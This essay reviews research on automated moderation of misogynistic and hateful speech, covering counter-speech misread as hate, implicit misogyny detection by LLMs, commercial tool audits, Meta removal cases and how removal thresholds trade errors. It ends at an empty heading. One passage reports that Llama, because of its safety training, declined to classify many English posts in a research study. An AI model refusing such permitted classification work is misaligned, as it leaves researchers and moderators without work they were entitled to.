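A woman who quotes an abusive message repeats its words without using them as abuse. Much counter-speech (replies that challenge hateful posts) does the same, because it is hard to rebut a claim without repeating some of it.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether software can tell the difference. They took hateful statements and paired them with replies that human experts had written to oppose them. For example, a reply might repeat the claim that feminism is a divisive force in society in order to say that people who believe it have read only feminism's critics. The researchers then set two tasks, using the same texts:

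1. Decide whether the text uses hateful language or mentions it.
2. Decide whether the text is hate speech.

On the first task, OpenAI's GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies. On the second, it wrongly labelled 8.9% of the replies hate speech, so it often classified replies correctly despite misreading them on the first task. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of them. GPT-4 was more likely to wrongly flag replies it had misread. Across hate speech and a parallel test on misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread as use and 4.5% of those it had read correctly.

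Quotation marks seemed to make GPT-4 more likely to flag a reply, when they should have made it less likely. It flagged 28.6% of the replies that contained them and 7.2% of the others. Those percentages match two posts out of seven and six out of 83, so the finding rests on very few cases. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that writers use quotation marks to distance themselves from severe words, so GPT-4 may be reacting to the severity.

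GPT-4's false positive rate also depended on the group under discussion: it was 12.2% for replies about Jewish people and 1.2% for replies about women. The lower rate is encouraging for feminist counter-speech, but the test replies were easier to classify than many real posts because they quoted so little. The longest run of words that a reply shared with the original statement averaged only 3.4 words, whereas a woman who copies out a whole abusive message and adds one sentence produces a post that is mostly abuse.

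Better instructions cut GPT-4's false positives from 8.9% to 1.6%. The researchers gave the model a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, added examples and asked it to think step by step. With these instructions, it also caught less of the real hate speech, 77.6% compared with 80.0% before.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models probably confuse use and mention less often. The success of the instructions suggests that GPT-4 could already tell the two apart fairly well but did not do so unless asked. A platform that uses an LLM to enforce a written policy should therefore state in the policy that quoting abuse to condemn it is allowed.

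Training data can cause the same error in classifiers that are not given a policy. Gligorić and colleagues cite a typical question for annotators, which asks whether a text contains hateful or disrespectful language. An annotator could truthfully answer yes for a post that quotes a slur to object to it. A classifier trained on such answers then learns to flag posts that quote slurs.

Gligorić and colleagues warn that their remedy might let harmful posts spread disguised as counter-speech. An abuser could write "Nobody should call this woman a" followed by a slur, and post it under every photograph she shares. Telling such abuse from real counter-speech again depends on the speaker's purpose, which the text may not reveal.

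### Testing for one mistake at a time

An overall score can hide a classifier's failure on a small group of posts. *HateCheck* (2020) avoids this by grouping short test sentences according to the ability they test. It pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that resemble them, so a classifier cannot pass by reacting to keywords.

*Checking HateCheck* (2022), which uses the set to study how models learn, lists 29 separate tests. The ones that matter most here are these:

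| Test | Correct answer | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 144 |
| Harmless words spelled like a slur | Not hateful | 30 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 81 |
| Condemning hate while quoting it | Not hateful | 173 |
| Condemning hate while referring to it directly | Not hateful | 141 |

A program that flagged every slur would classify all 144 hateful uses correctly and all 111 harmless ones incorrectly. Its overall accuracy across the three tests would be 56%, which looks mediocre. Reporting the scores separately, as 100%, 0% and 0%, shows that the program doesn't distinguish hateful uses from harmless ones.

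In one test sentence, the writer calls statements such as "[group] are scum" deeply hurtful. This is easy to interpret because the condemnation is explicit and in the same sentence as the quotation. A classifier should at least pass such tests, but passing them doesn't show that it will correctly classify a screenshot of abuse with a weary caption, or a slur between friends when nothing in the text shows that they are friends. Researchers have since written versions of the tests in other languages.

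### Black women who describe racism

Misogynoir, a term Moya Bailey coined in 2008, is hostility toward Black women that combines racism and misogyny. One form is dismissing a Black woman's complaint as mere anger, drawing on the stereotype of the "angry Black woman". Critics call this tone policing because it attacks how she speaks without answering what she says.

Researchers collected tweets about four Black women who had publicly described discrimination at technology companies, among them the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They labelled 162 tweets as misogynoir and 2,976 as supportive, then scored them all with Perspective. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged a third of the misogynoir tweets, but nine in ten of the tweets it flagged supported the women.

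Precision was low partly because only 5% of the tweets in the set were hostile. On a sample with equal numbers of hostile and non-hostile tweets, Perspective's precision was 0.66. But Perspective also tended to flag swearing, including by people who were furious on the women's behalf. HateSonar tended to flag mentions of race and racism, and it scored the bare question "how is that racist" as probably hateful or offensive. Tweets that calmly told a woman to get over being fired were not flagged.

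Neither tool was designed to detect misogynoir, and the researchers had to treat HateSonar's "offensive" label as if it meant hostile, so some of the mismatch comes from their method. The mismatch would still affect a platform that used a general toxicity tool to police attacks on women.

Dialect also misleads classifiers. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When a Black woman swears in a tweet about racism, her dialect, her topic and her swearing can all mislead the classifier.

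### Posts that Meta removed

Laboratory tests show which mistakes software can make, but in platforms' actual decisions, software is often only one cause of wrongful removals. Golunova (2025), in *A Misogynistic Glitch?*, argues that automated moderation fails women both by missing abuse and by restricting the posts in which they expose it. However, some of her examples involve rules and human moderators as much as algorithms.

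Facebook's removals of posts saying "men are scum" became controversial in 2017. Many women had used that phrase, and similar ones such as "men are trash", to protest against male violence. The removals correctly applied Facebook's rule at the time, which treated attacks on men and women alike, so a more accurate classifier would have removed more of these posts. Critics of the removals therefore have to argue for a different rule, such as one that accounts for unequal power or obvious exaggeration.

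In 2023 the dispute reached the Oversight Board in a case about two Instagram posts by a Swedish user. The unusually thorough documentation of the case lets readers trace who made each mistake.

One post was a video in which a woman describes an abusive relationship, without graphic detail. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Violence against women* (2024) notes that the caption gave a helpline number and mentioned the International Day for the Elimination of Violence against Women. It also said that "men murder, rape and abuse women mentally and physically" every day. The Oversight Board set out what happened next:

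1. A Meta classifier flagged the post as possible hate speech.
2. Because of a bug, the system created two review jobs for the same post.
3. Two reviewers each looked at it twice, and each decided both times that it broke the rules.
4. Meta removed the post and put a strike, or penalty point, on the user's account.

The software made the original error, and human reviewers then repeated it four times. Meta reversed the decision only after the Board took up the case. Meta's *First Bundled Case About Violence Against Women* explains that its experts had found the caption to be a "qualified behavioral statement" that raises awareness of violence. They read it as a claim about what some men do, while the reviewers had apparently read it as a claim about all men, and the grammar allows either reading.

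In the other post, a woman calls herself a man-hater but says she does not hate all men. She compares men to snakes, saying that most snakes are harmless but that the poisonous ones affect how people approach them all. The Oversight Board records that about 150,000 people viewed the post and that Meta removed it after users reported it. She appealed, and a human reviewer upheld the removal. She received another strike and could not create live videos.

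A classifier does not seem to have triggered this removal, and Meta defended it throughout. Meta's *Second Bundled Case About Violence Against Women* (2023) argues that its allowances for sharing experiences and calling out intolerance did not cover the video. This argument has some merit, because hate speech often compares people to animals. But the speaker used the comparison to explain a fear, and said outright that it did not apply to every man.

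The Oversight Board overturned both removals. In *Violence against women* (2023), it asked Meta to state in its public policy that users may condemn gender-based violence or raise awareness of it, and to update its guidance for reviewers. Gligorić and colleagues did something similar for GPT-4. Both the reviewers and the model needed to know that the exception existed and how to recognise it.

Reclaimed slurs have caused similar removals. Gay Sonoma, a local news site, reports that Meta removed a Brazilian post under its hateful conduct policy. One of the post's images said that every "sapatão", a Portuguese slur for lesbians that many lesbians now use with pride, is a force. But the policy allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way. Meta restored the post after the case reached the Board, which criticised the company for "repeated errors" in applying this exception.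 It is unclear whether a classifier or a moderator removed the post.

It is equally unclear whether a classifier was responsible in the case of Clementine Ford, an Australian feminist writer. Golunova reports that Facebook suspended Ford's account several times after she exposed sexist threats from other users, while automated removal missed the threats themselves. She presents the suspensions as a failure of automated account removal but cites no evidence of how Facebook reached them. A classifier could have reacted to the quoted threats, or the men who sent them could have reported her and a hurried moderator could have made the same mistake.

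## Why do classifiers miss subtle misogyny?

Subtle misogyny depends on something the writer leaves out and expects readers to fill in. People who can fill it in recognise the insult, but a classifier that relies on abusive words misses it. LLMs have much more background knowledge and catch far more of these posts. However, researchers have mostly tested them on collections in which every post is misogynistic, and such tests don't measure how many harmless posts the models would flag.

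### What the reader has to supply

Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, borrow a term for the missing part from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In his account of argument, a warrant is the assumption, often unstated, that connects a reason to a claim. One of their examples is an Italian Facebook comment that compares a singer with another woman: "Pozzi was better, she didn't sing but...the job was the same." To see the insult, a reader has to:

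1. recognise Pozzi as Moana Pozzi, a famous porn actress
2. notice that the comment gives the singer the same job as Pozzi
3. conclude that the writer is accusing the singer of selling sex rather than music
4. supply the warrant, which is that a woman who does this deserves contempt.

The comment contains no abusive words. The LLM that Muti and colleagues tested took it to mean that Pozzi was the better singer, although the comment says she didn't sing.

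Readers need to know only a stereotype to understand some posts. In one English joke, a man complains that his wife objects to the pet name "sandwich making machine". The joke makes sense only to people who know the stereotype that women belong in the kitchen. "Women are too kind for politics" assumes that women are gentle by nature and that politics is no place for gentle people.

Other posts require knowledge of the news. After Giulia Cecchettin's ex-boyfriend murdered her in November 2023, her sister Elena publicly blamed Italy's patriarchal culture. Crescenzi and colleagues quote a comment on a post that proposed Elena as woman of the year. The comment praises dignified silence and sarcastically adds that the show must go on. Readers who know the case see this as a demand that a bereaved woman stop talking about male violence.

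Slang can hide the target. An LLM without a dictionary mistook "roasties", an incel insult for women, for something women wear. Sarcasm reverses the meaning of a post, so the comment "The female superiority" could be praise or mockery.

### Classifiers that rely on surface words

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, tested whether classifiers had learned to recognise sexism or only its usual vocabulary. They asked crowdworkers to make sexist messages harmless by changing as few words as possible. For example, "Women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". A word-count classifier had an F1 of about 0.90 on ordinary tweets but less than 0.70 when the edited messages replaced the harmless tweets. More advanced models also did much worse.

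The high score on ordinary tweets came partly from how researchers had collected them. On the same tweets, a program that labeled a tweet sexist whenever it contained a gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress", reached a macro F1 of 0.73.

Waseem and Hovy's classifier associated "kat", from the name of a cooking-show contestant, with sexism. When Samory's crowdworkers relabelled a sample of the tweets, they judged many of the attacks on her to be rude but not sexist. A classifier trained on the new labels associated her name with harmless tweets.

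Polite wording also made sexism harder for software to detect. Perspective gave lower toxicity scores to sexist tweets from a collection of benevolent sexism than to non-sexist tweets from a collection of hostile tweets. Any threshold low enough to catch most of the polite sexism would also have flagged many rude but harmless tweets.

The hardest test used statements from psychologists' questionnaires on sexism, such as "Men are better leaders than women." The best classifier reached an F1 of only 0.72 on them, even after training on similar statements, but the majority of five crowdworkers gave the expected answer for 97% of them. Most of the exceptions involved benevolent sexism or sexism against men.

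Adding the edited messages to the training data made the classifiers more robust without making them worse on ordinary tweets. But implicit examples are scarce, because researchers usually search for posts by keyword. *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights* (Muti, Emmery and colleagues, 2025) cites a count across seven hate speech datasets in which explicit hate was on average three times as common as implicit. Abusive users also change their wording to avoid filters and keep their accounts, so the examples go out of date.

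### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2024, Muti and colleagues tested models on 1,120 Italian Facebook comments, mostly replies to news articles about women, and 2,409 English posts from which they had filtered out explicit slurs. All were misogynistic. Encoder models trained on labelled data flagged only 38% of the Italian comments and 34% of the English posts. Llama 3, an LLM from Meta with 8 billion parameters, flagged 74% and 72% when its instructions included a few examples.

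The researchers then asked the LLMs to spell out each post's unstated assumption before classifying it. This lowered Llama's recall but raised that of Mistral, a weaker model. One comment called a woman an anorexic liar. Llama reasoned that anorexia affects both sexes and concluded that the comment was not misogynistic, although the Italian word for "anorexic" had a feminine ending.

Some of Llama's apparent misses were refusals. Its safety training made it decline to discuss many English posts, and the researchers counted each refusal as a miss. Counting refusals as correct would have raised its best English score to 91%.

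Muti and colleagues also checked 300 explanations by hand. The models misstated the implied assumption in about two-thirds of the Italian cases and half of the English ones. Of the English posts the model labelled correctly, 37% had a wrong explanation. The researchers report that every correctly labelled Italian comment also had a wrong explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that about a third of the Italian explanations were right.

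The 2025 study by Muti and colleagues suggests that LLMs often matched words when classifying implicit misogyny. Experts sorted 900 implicitly misogynistic posts into 13 categories, such as mocking, double standards and victim blaming, and the researchers asked LLMs to do the same. One model chose victim blaming for an Italian comment saying that women can't be blamed for being stupid, apparently because the Italian words for "blame" and "blaming" are similar. A model also classified a post mentioning "the next girl to reject me" as rejection of feminism.

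The best macro F1 was 0.16 in English and 0.22 in Italian, compared with about 0.08 and 0.07 for random guessing. These scores understate the models' ability, because the experts often disagreed about the categories too, and GPT-4o mini did better when it could answer in its own words. It correctly explained the implied meaning of 76 of 100 English posts and 62 of 100 Italian ones.

A model can correctly flag a misogynistic comment, and so get it removed, for the wrong reason, such as that it contains the word "blame". That model will probably also flag harmless comments that contain the word, and the platform would give the commenter a false explanation of the decision.

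### Looking up the missing background

Crescenzi and colleagues tested whether LLMs do better when software looks up the missing knowledge for them. They used Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion parameters, on the same Italian comments and nearly the same English posts. The simplest help for the Italian comments was the headline of the news story each comment answered. Adding it raised recall from 0.77 to 0.89 with English instructions and from 0.84 to 0.87 with Italian ones.

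They then added retrieval, which works as follows:

1. The software searches one of three sources: Wikipedia, a list of slang from Wiktionary, or two books on misogyny, one of them Kate Manne's *Down Girl*. For Wikipedia, it looks up the names mentioned in the post or headline.
2. It discards passages that aren't similar enough to the post and shortens long ones.
3. It adds the remaining text to the LLM's instructions.
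4. The LLM decides whether the post is misogynistic and explains the implied assumption.

On the Italian comments, the feminist books gave the highest recall, 0.923, followed by slang with 0.916. Wikipedia reached 0.88 at best, slightly below the headline alone. The software found a slang entry for fewer than 10% of the comments, yet recall with slang was five points higher than with the headline alone. For the entries alone to explain this gain, more than half of the comments with an entry would have had to change from missed to caught. Some of the gain therefore probably came from other differences in the instructions.

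Retrieval did not help in English. Llama flagged 96.6% of the English posts without retrieval, 96.2% with Wikipedia, 80.6% with slang and 72.3% with the feminist books. Many of the English posts were short, fairly explicit jokes that needed little background, so the extra text may have distracted the model. Crescenzi and colleagues warn that the difference between the languages does not show that retrieval works better in Italian, because the two datasets also differ in how implicit their posts are.

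Retrieval improved the explanations in both languages. Two of the researchers judged explanations of 100 posts per language without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred an explanation based on retrieval in 88 Italian judgements and the one without it in 18. In English, the counts were 86 and 27. For the comment about Elena Cecchettin, the model's explanation without retrieval was that women are exploited to attract attention. With Wikipedia, its explanation was the correct one, that the comment assumes women who speak publicly about their suffering are undignified. But in 61 of the 200 Italian judgements, the researchers found neither kind of explanation good enough to choose.

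Recall does not measure false positives. Suppose a news story gets 1,000 comments, of which 50 are misogynistic, and the software catches 46 of them, a recall of 0.92. If it also flags 5% of the harmless comments, about half of its flags are wrong. If it flags 20%, four in five are wrong, but recall is still 0.92. Adding passages about misogyny to the instructions could make an LLM more likely to flag a harmless comment, such as one thanking Cecchettin for speaking out, but the experiment did not test for this.

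### Errors in commercial moderation tools

Many websites use moderation tools from technology companies. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five of these tools in 2024 for *Lost in Moderation* (2025), using more than five million queries and four datasets with both hateful and harmless posts.

The table compares results on two of the datasets. ToxiGen contains implicit hate, much of it written by a machine, while HateXplain contains short posts with explicit hate. "Missed" is the share of hateful posts that a tool did not flag, and "wrongly flagged" is the share of harmless posts that it flagged.

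| Tool | ToxiGen: missed | ToxiGen: wrongly flagged | HateXplain: missed | HateXplain: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 20% | 44% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 4% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 10% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 6% | 9% | 41% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 21% | 42% |

OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen may be a misprint, since Hartmann and colleagues report 70% accuracy on the same test, which implies a miss rate of about 54%.

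All five tools missed more hate on ToxiGen and wrongly flagged more harmless posts on HateXplain. Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the tools' mistakes and read about 2,000 of those mistakes. The tools relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Neutral sentences containing such words made up 6% to 27% of the false positives, depending on the tool, and counter-speech made up 6% to 9%. In the most extreme case, Google's tool flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen posts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

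Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses. The tools missed some hateful posts because they contained pleasant words such as "lucky" or "health", and others because they referred to their targets by names the tools did not recognise.

Hartmann and colleagues found that the tools were most accurate on posts about women and noticeably less accurate on posts about LGBTQ people, so the miss rates in the table probably overstate how often the tools miss misogyny. Perspective's miss rate is also high partly because of the threshold the auditors chose. It scored a hateful ToxiGen post above a harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful posts.

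### Hostility phrased as concern for women

Implicit hostility is especially hard to separate from political opinion in arguments about trans women. *The subtle language of exclusion* (Lu and Jurgens, 2022) studies tweets by people who reject trans women as women and present this as a defence of women's safety and rights. Lu and Jurgens call these people "trans-exclusionary radical feminists", a label that some of them consider derogatory, and many call themselves "gender critical" instead.

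Lu and Jurgens labelled 580 tweets about gender and trans people and judged that 34% contained a transphobic argument. They counted three kinds: bad-faith arguments, concerns about trans women in women's sports, and the exclusion of trans women on biological grounds. Agreement on the labels was moderate, with an alpha of 0.53. An encoder model trained on these labels had an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.44 for Perspective, but the test set had only about 58 tweets, so both figures are rough.

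The main objection is that some of these tweets express legally protected political opinions. Parliaments and sports bodies debate who may compete in women's events, and Meta's current policy lets users call for excluding people from sports by sex. A platform that removed everything Lu and Jurgens labelled transphobic would suppress one side of that debate.

Lu and Jurgens's own examples support this objection. They labelled one tweet transphobic although it said only that governments can easily sideline women's rights and didn't mention trans people. They also disagreed about a tweet that called gender a form of oppression, because its author could have been rejting trans identities or arguing for more fluid ones. The classifier flagged another tweet that asked how anyone can tell a "genuine" trans person from a predator. Lu and Jurgens considered the question probably innocuous, but many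 trans people would find the comparison insulting.

The case for acting on such tweets is that they do harm collectively, even if each seems mild. Lu and Jurgens argue that this rhetoric marginalises trans women and that some of the people behind it harass them and publish their private details. A minority of the Oversight Board made a similar argument about gender identity videos on Meta's platforms.

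Lu and Jurgens oppose using their software to remove posts or ban users automatically. They want it to help trans people decide whom to engage with, which would protect readers without silencing authors. They also built a classifier that identifies whole accounts, partly from whom each user follows, with an F1 of 0.93. A whole account is much better evidence than a single tweet. A model they trained to recognise such authors from one tweet wrongly flagged about 45% of the tweets that other users had written on the same topic. But removing a post because of whom its author follows would punish people for their associations.

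### Languages with less data

Most of this research covers English, and models make additional errors in other languages. Muti and colleagues tried three LLMs built for Italian, and none produced a usable explanation. When an Italian comment mocked a woman's "midnight" whining, Llama misread it as a reference to witches.

Hausa, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers, had no dataset for detecting sexism until Muhammad, Hassan and Inuwa-Dutse built one (*Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa*, 2025). They asked 66 native speakers to define sexism and give everyday examples of it. Bilingual experts translated posts from Kirk and colleagues' English dataset and relabelled them to fit local norms. Translation adds examples quickly but can't supply the proverbs and insults that exist only in Hausa. The survey was meant to collect these, but 87% of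 the participants were men, so the examples may leave out much of what women hear.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.88 on the Hausa data when its instructions included five examples. With ten examples, its accuracy unexpectedly fell from 87% to 70%, so the results may not be reliable. The sexist and harmless examples also came largely from different sources, so a model could score well by learning differences in topic, as with Samory's tweets.

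GPT-5 correctly labelled a saying about women as ornaments as sexist. But it also flagged a question about whether a woman is better off at home, apparently because the question resembled the common claim that she is. It missed a sarcastic remark about women that was also phrased as a question. Native speakers easily notice such small grammatical cues, but models have trouble learning them from a small dataset.

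### Have newer models closed the gap?

LLMs miss much less implicit misogyny than older classifiers. On the Italian comments, recall rose from 0.38 for an encoder model to 0.74 for Llama 3 and 0.92 for Llama 3.1 with retrieval. On the English posts, it rose from 0.34 to 0.72 and then 0.97. Both Llama models are small by current standards, so a stronger LLM might do even better.

It is much less clear whether these gains came with more false positives. The best evidence comes from datasets that also contain harmless posts. Alajmi and Pergola combined a trained model with a simulated panel and reached a macro F1 of 0.92 on Kirk and colleagues' data. Their system could not have scored that high if it had flagged large numbers of harmless posts. However, they did not report precision and recall separately, and most of the sexist posts in that dataset are more explicit than the Italian comments.

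The LLM panel lowered the scores for the two categories closest to legitimate debate. One requires separating victim-blaming from neutral statements about risk, and the other, support for discrimination from good-faith argument about women's rights. For animosity, the category that covers implicit sexism, the F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.66 with one LLM as the panel and fell to 0.52 with the other.

More capable models may not resolve every disagreement, because some disagreements are about what counts as misogyny. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026) reports that LLMs struggled to reproduce labels based on psychological research. The researchers attribute this largely to the models reflecting mainstream views of misogyny. A model that follows majority opinion would tend to miss forms of sexism that most people accept. A platform could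 reduce this problem by writing its own definition of misogyny into the model's instructions.

False positives would be fairly easy to test for directly. The 1,120 Italian comments came from discussions under 104 posts, and those discussions presumably also contain harmless comments. Running the same models on the harmless comments would show how many they flag.

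## How does the removal threshold trade one error for the other?

When a platform raises its removal threshold, it wrongly removes fewer permitted posts but misses more abuse. Lowering the threshold does the opposite. Because abuse is a small share of all posts, even a classifier that is usually right can remove several permitted posts for every violating one if the threshold is too low. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each error is, which is a question of values. Meta changed its settings in January 2025, which provides some evidence of what happens when a very large platform does so.

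### Why most removals can be wrong

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 comments, and 1% of them, or 10,000, break its rule on gender-based hate speech. Its classifier has a recall of 85%, so it removes 8,500 of the violating comments. It also wrongly removes 5% of the 990,000 permitted comments, or 49,500. Its precision is 8,500 out of 58,000 removed comments, or about 15%.

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of permitted posts that the classifier wrongly flags, is:

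precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

At the base rate of the HatEval competition's test sets, where 42% of the tweets were hateful, the same classifier would have a precision of 92%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the low end of the estimate that Kirk and colleagues cite, its precision would be under 2%.

Suppose the platform raises the threshold until precision reaches 91% and recall falls to 50%. The system correctly removes 5,000 comments. Those are 91% of all removals, so it wrongly removes about 495 others. That is one in 2,000 permitted comments, compared with one in 20 at the lower threshold.

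Few classifiers achieve this. When Guest and colleagues tuned BERT to find half the misogynistic entries in their Reddit data, its precision was 38%, even though misogyny was eight times as common there as in this example.

| | Low threshold | High threshold | No removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating comments removed | 8,500 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Violating comments missed | 1,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Permitted comments removed | 49,500 | 495 | 0 |
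| Precision | 15% | 91% | – |

The low threshold catches 3,500 more violating comments than the high one but wrongly removes about 49,000 more permitted ones, or 14 for each extra catch. It is better only if missing a violating comment does more than 14 times as much harm as removing a permitted one. Many people would say a missed rape threat does that much harm, but few would say so of a missed sexist joke.

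### A rule for setting the threshold

Decision theory turns this comparison into a rule. Let cFP be the cost of wrongly removing a permitted post, cFN the cost of leaving up a violating one, and *p* the probability that a particular post violates the rule. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and leaving it up is a mistake with probability p. The expected costs are:

- remove: (1 − p) × cFP
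- leave up: p × cFN

Removal is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

remove when p > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, cFP is 4, cFN is 1 and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. With those weights, the low threshold in the table has a weighted error total of 199,500, about twenty times the 10,000 from removing nothing, and the high threshold has a total of 6,980.

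Every removal threshold implies a judgment about how bad a wrongful removal is relative to a miss, whether or not anyone at the platform has thought about it. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, while a threshold of 0.95 implies that a wrongful removal is 19 times as bad as a miss.

The removal threshold is the lowest score at which a post is removed, while precision is the share of all removals that were correct. If the scores are accurate probabilities and the threshold is 0.8, precision will be above 80%, because most removed posts score above the threshold. A platform can therefore report 91% precision even if it was much less sure about some of the posts it removed.

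No experiment can measure cFP and cFN. Truth on the Market (2025), a site for commentary on law and economics, describes the decision as a choice between erring toward too much speech and erring toward too little. Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, points out that harassment can drive people to silence themselves. On that view, failing to remove harassment also reduces speech, so cFN should be higher than it first appears.

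### When to ask a person

A platform can also pay a person to review the post. Let cR be the cost of one review, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. Review then costs cR whether or not the post is hate speech.

Leaving the post up is cheaper than review when p × cFN is less than cR, and automatic removal is cheaper when (1 − p) × cFP is less than cR. This gives three zones:

- leave up without review when p < cR / cFN
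- send to a person when p is between the two limits
- remove automatically when p > 1 − cR / cFP

With cFP at 4, cFN at 1 and cR at 0.2, posts scoring between 0.2 and 0.95 go to a reviewer. These include the marcher's post about proud sluts, which the invented word-count classifier described earlier scored at 0.82. A system with a single threshold of 0.8 would have removed it. "Women are too kind for politics" scored 0.14, so it stays up without review. If the developers had trained the classifier on the share of annotators who objected, and the post had scored 0.4 as a result, a reviewer would see it.

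Review is worth most when p is 0.8, because the two automatic options each have an expected cost of 0.8 there. If cR were above 0.8, the middle zone would disappear. A long review backlog in effect raises cR. Doubling cR to 0.4 shrinks the zone to values of p between 0.4 and 0.9.

According to *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025), platforms have run hate speech classifiers with two confidence thresholds, a lower one for sending a post to a reviewer and a very high one for removing it automatically. In *How We Review Content* (2020), Meta announced that it would extend automatic removal to more kinds of violation where there was "an extremely high likelihood of violation".

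The upper limit, 1 − cR / cFP, does not contain cFN. Making a violation more serious therefore lowers the probability at which a post goes to review, but not the probability at which it is removed automatically. This is odd for a rape threat, and it happens because the rule ignores the time a post spends in the queue. If a missed threat costs 20 and does half its harm before a reviewer reaches it, review costs 0.2 + 10p, and the limit for automatic removal falls from 0.95 to about 0.27. Hiding the post until a reviewer has seen it would avoid much of that harm, and would harm the author less than removal if the classifier was wrong.

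### When reviewers err and scores mislead

Reviewers do make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of permitted posts and 10% of violating ones, review costs 0.2 plus the expected cost of their errors:

review: cR + 0.1 × [(1 − p) × cFP + p × cFN]

With the same costs as before, the review zone shrinks from 0.2–0.95 to about 0.46–0.92, so more posts stay up or come down without review. The politics post with a score of 0.4 would now stay up without a reviewer seeing it. If reviewers were wrong 37.5% of the time, review would not be worthwhile at any score.

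Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that reviewers are equally reliable on every post. Posts fall in the middle zone because they are hard to classify, and they tend to be hard for reviewers too. The Swedish video about an abusive relationship went through four reviews, and a fifth under the same guidance would probably have raised the cost without improving accuracy.

The rule also treats the score as a probability. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 violate the content policy. Many classifiers are poorly calibrated, often because of their training data.

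Suppose half the training posts were violations. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 that a post violates the rule. On a platform where only 1% of posts are violations, there are 99 permitted posts for each violating one, so the odds for a post with the same score are 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. A platform that removed everything above 0.8 would remove some posts that were 96% likely to be within the rules. To find posts with a real probability of 0.8, it would need a threshold of about 0.9975.

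The platform can fix this by drawing a random sample of live posts at each score, having people label them, and using the share of violations they find in place of the score. But a score can be right on average and still wrong for one group. One correction applied to all posts would leave the gap that Park and colleagues found between harmless sentences about women and about men. The corrected score would also reflect the disagreements among the people who label the sample.

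### One removal in ten, or one post in a thousand

Meta began publishing a worldwide precision figure in December 2025. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

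The 2025 report describes the same mistakes in two ways, as about one in ten of the removed posts and as fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The rates differ because Meta removed less than 1% of everything people posted. Out of 1,000,000 posts, that is fewer than 10,000 removals. If one in ten is wrong, fewer than 1,000 permitted posts are removed, which is 10% of removals but less than 0.1% of all posts.

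The second figure is small mainly because Meta does not remove more than 99% of posts. It is a fair estimate of how likely an ordinary post is to be removed by mistake. The first figure is the relevant one for someone whose post Meta has just removed, but it is an average, and the risk is higher for people who repeat abusers' words when writing about abuse.

The absolute numbers are large either way. Nightingale, writing for the conservative news site The Post Millennial, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or over half a million a day in total. Not all such errors come from thresholds. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025.

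Precision does not count the abusive posts a platform misses. A platform that removed only the hundred most blatant threats each day would have a precision close to 100% but would leave nearly all abuse online. Meta's figure can therefore improve either because its software got better at telling abusive posts from acceptable ones or because Meta stopped acting on the difficult cases.

Meta also doesn't publish precision for each rule. Meta explains in *False Positive Volume* (2025) that it measures precision separately for different kinds of harm, because an overall figure mostly reflects the areas with the most removals. Each quarter, for example, Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam and on fewer than ten million posts and other items for violence and incitement. For hateful conduct, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the numbers of removals, appeals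 and restored posts, and the share of removed posts that Meta found before anyone reported them, but not precision.

Even a high error rate in hateful conduct removals would barely change overall precision. If about one removal in ten was wrong, 36.5 million wrongful removals imply about 365 million removals on Facebook in the quarter, of which only 1.2 million, roughly one in 300, were for hateful conduct. If half of those 1.2 million had been mistakes, overall precision would have dropped by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

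There is precedent for such a gap. According to EFF, an American digital rights organisation, leaked documents from 2020 showed that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Kayyali also thinks an average error rate of 10% is very unlikely to fall evenly on all users.

Finally, Meta assesses the accuracy of its own removals. Its *Precision* (2025) describes how the company samples removed posts and has people label them under its policies, sometimes with two labellers and a third to break ties. It describes no outside check, and the measure covers only "the majority" of removals. A removal counts as correct if it follows Meta's rules, so removing "men are scum" would have counted under the old rules. If the labellers misread a caption the same way the reviewers did, they will also label the mistaken removal as correct.

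### What Meta stopped looking for

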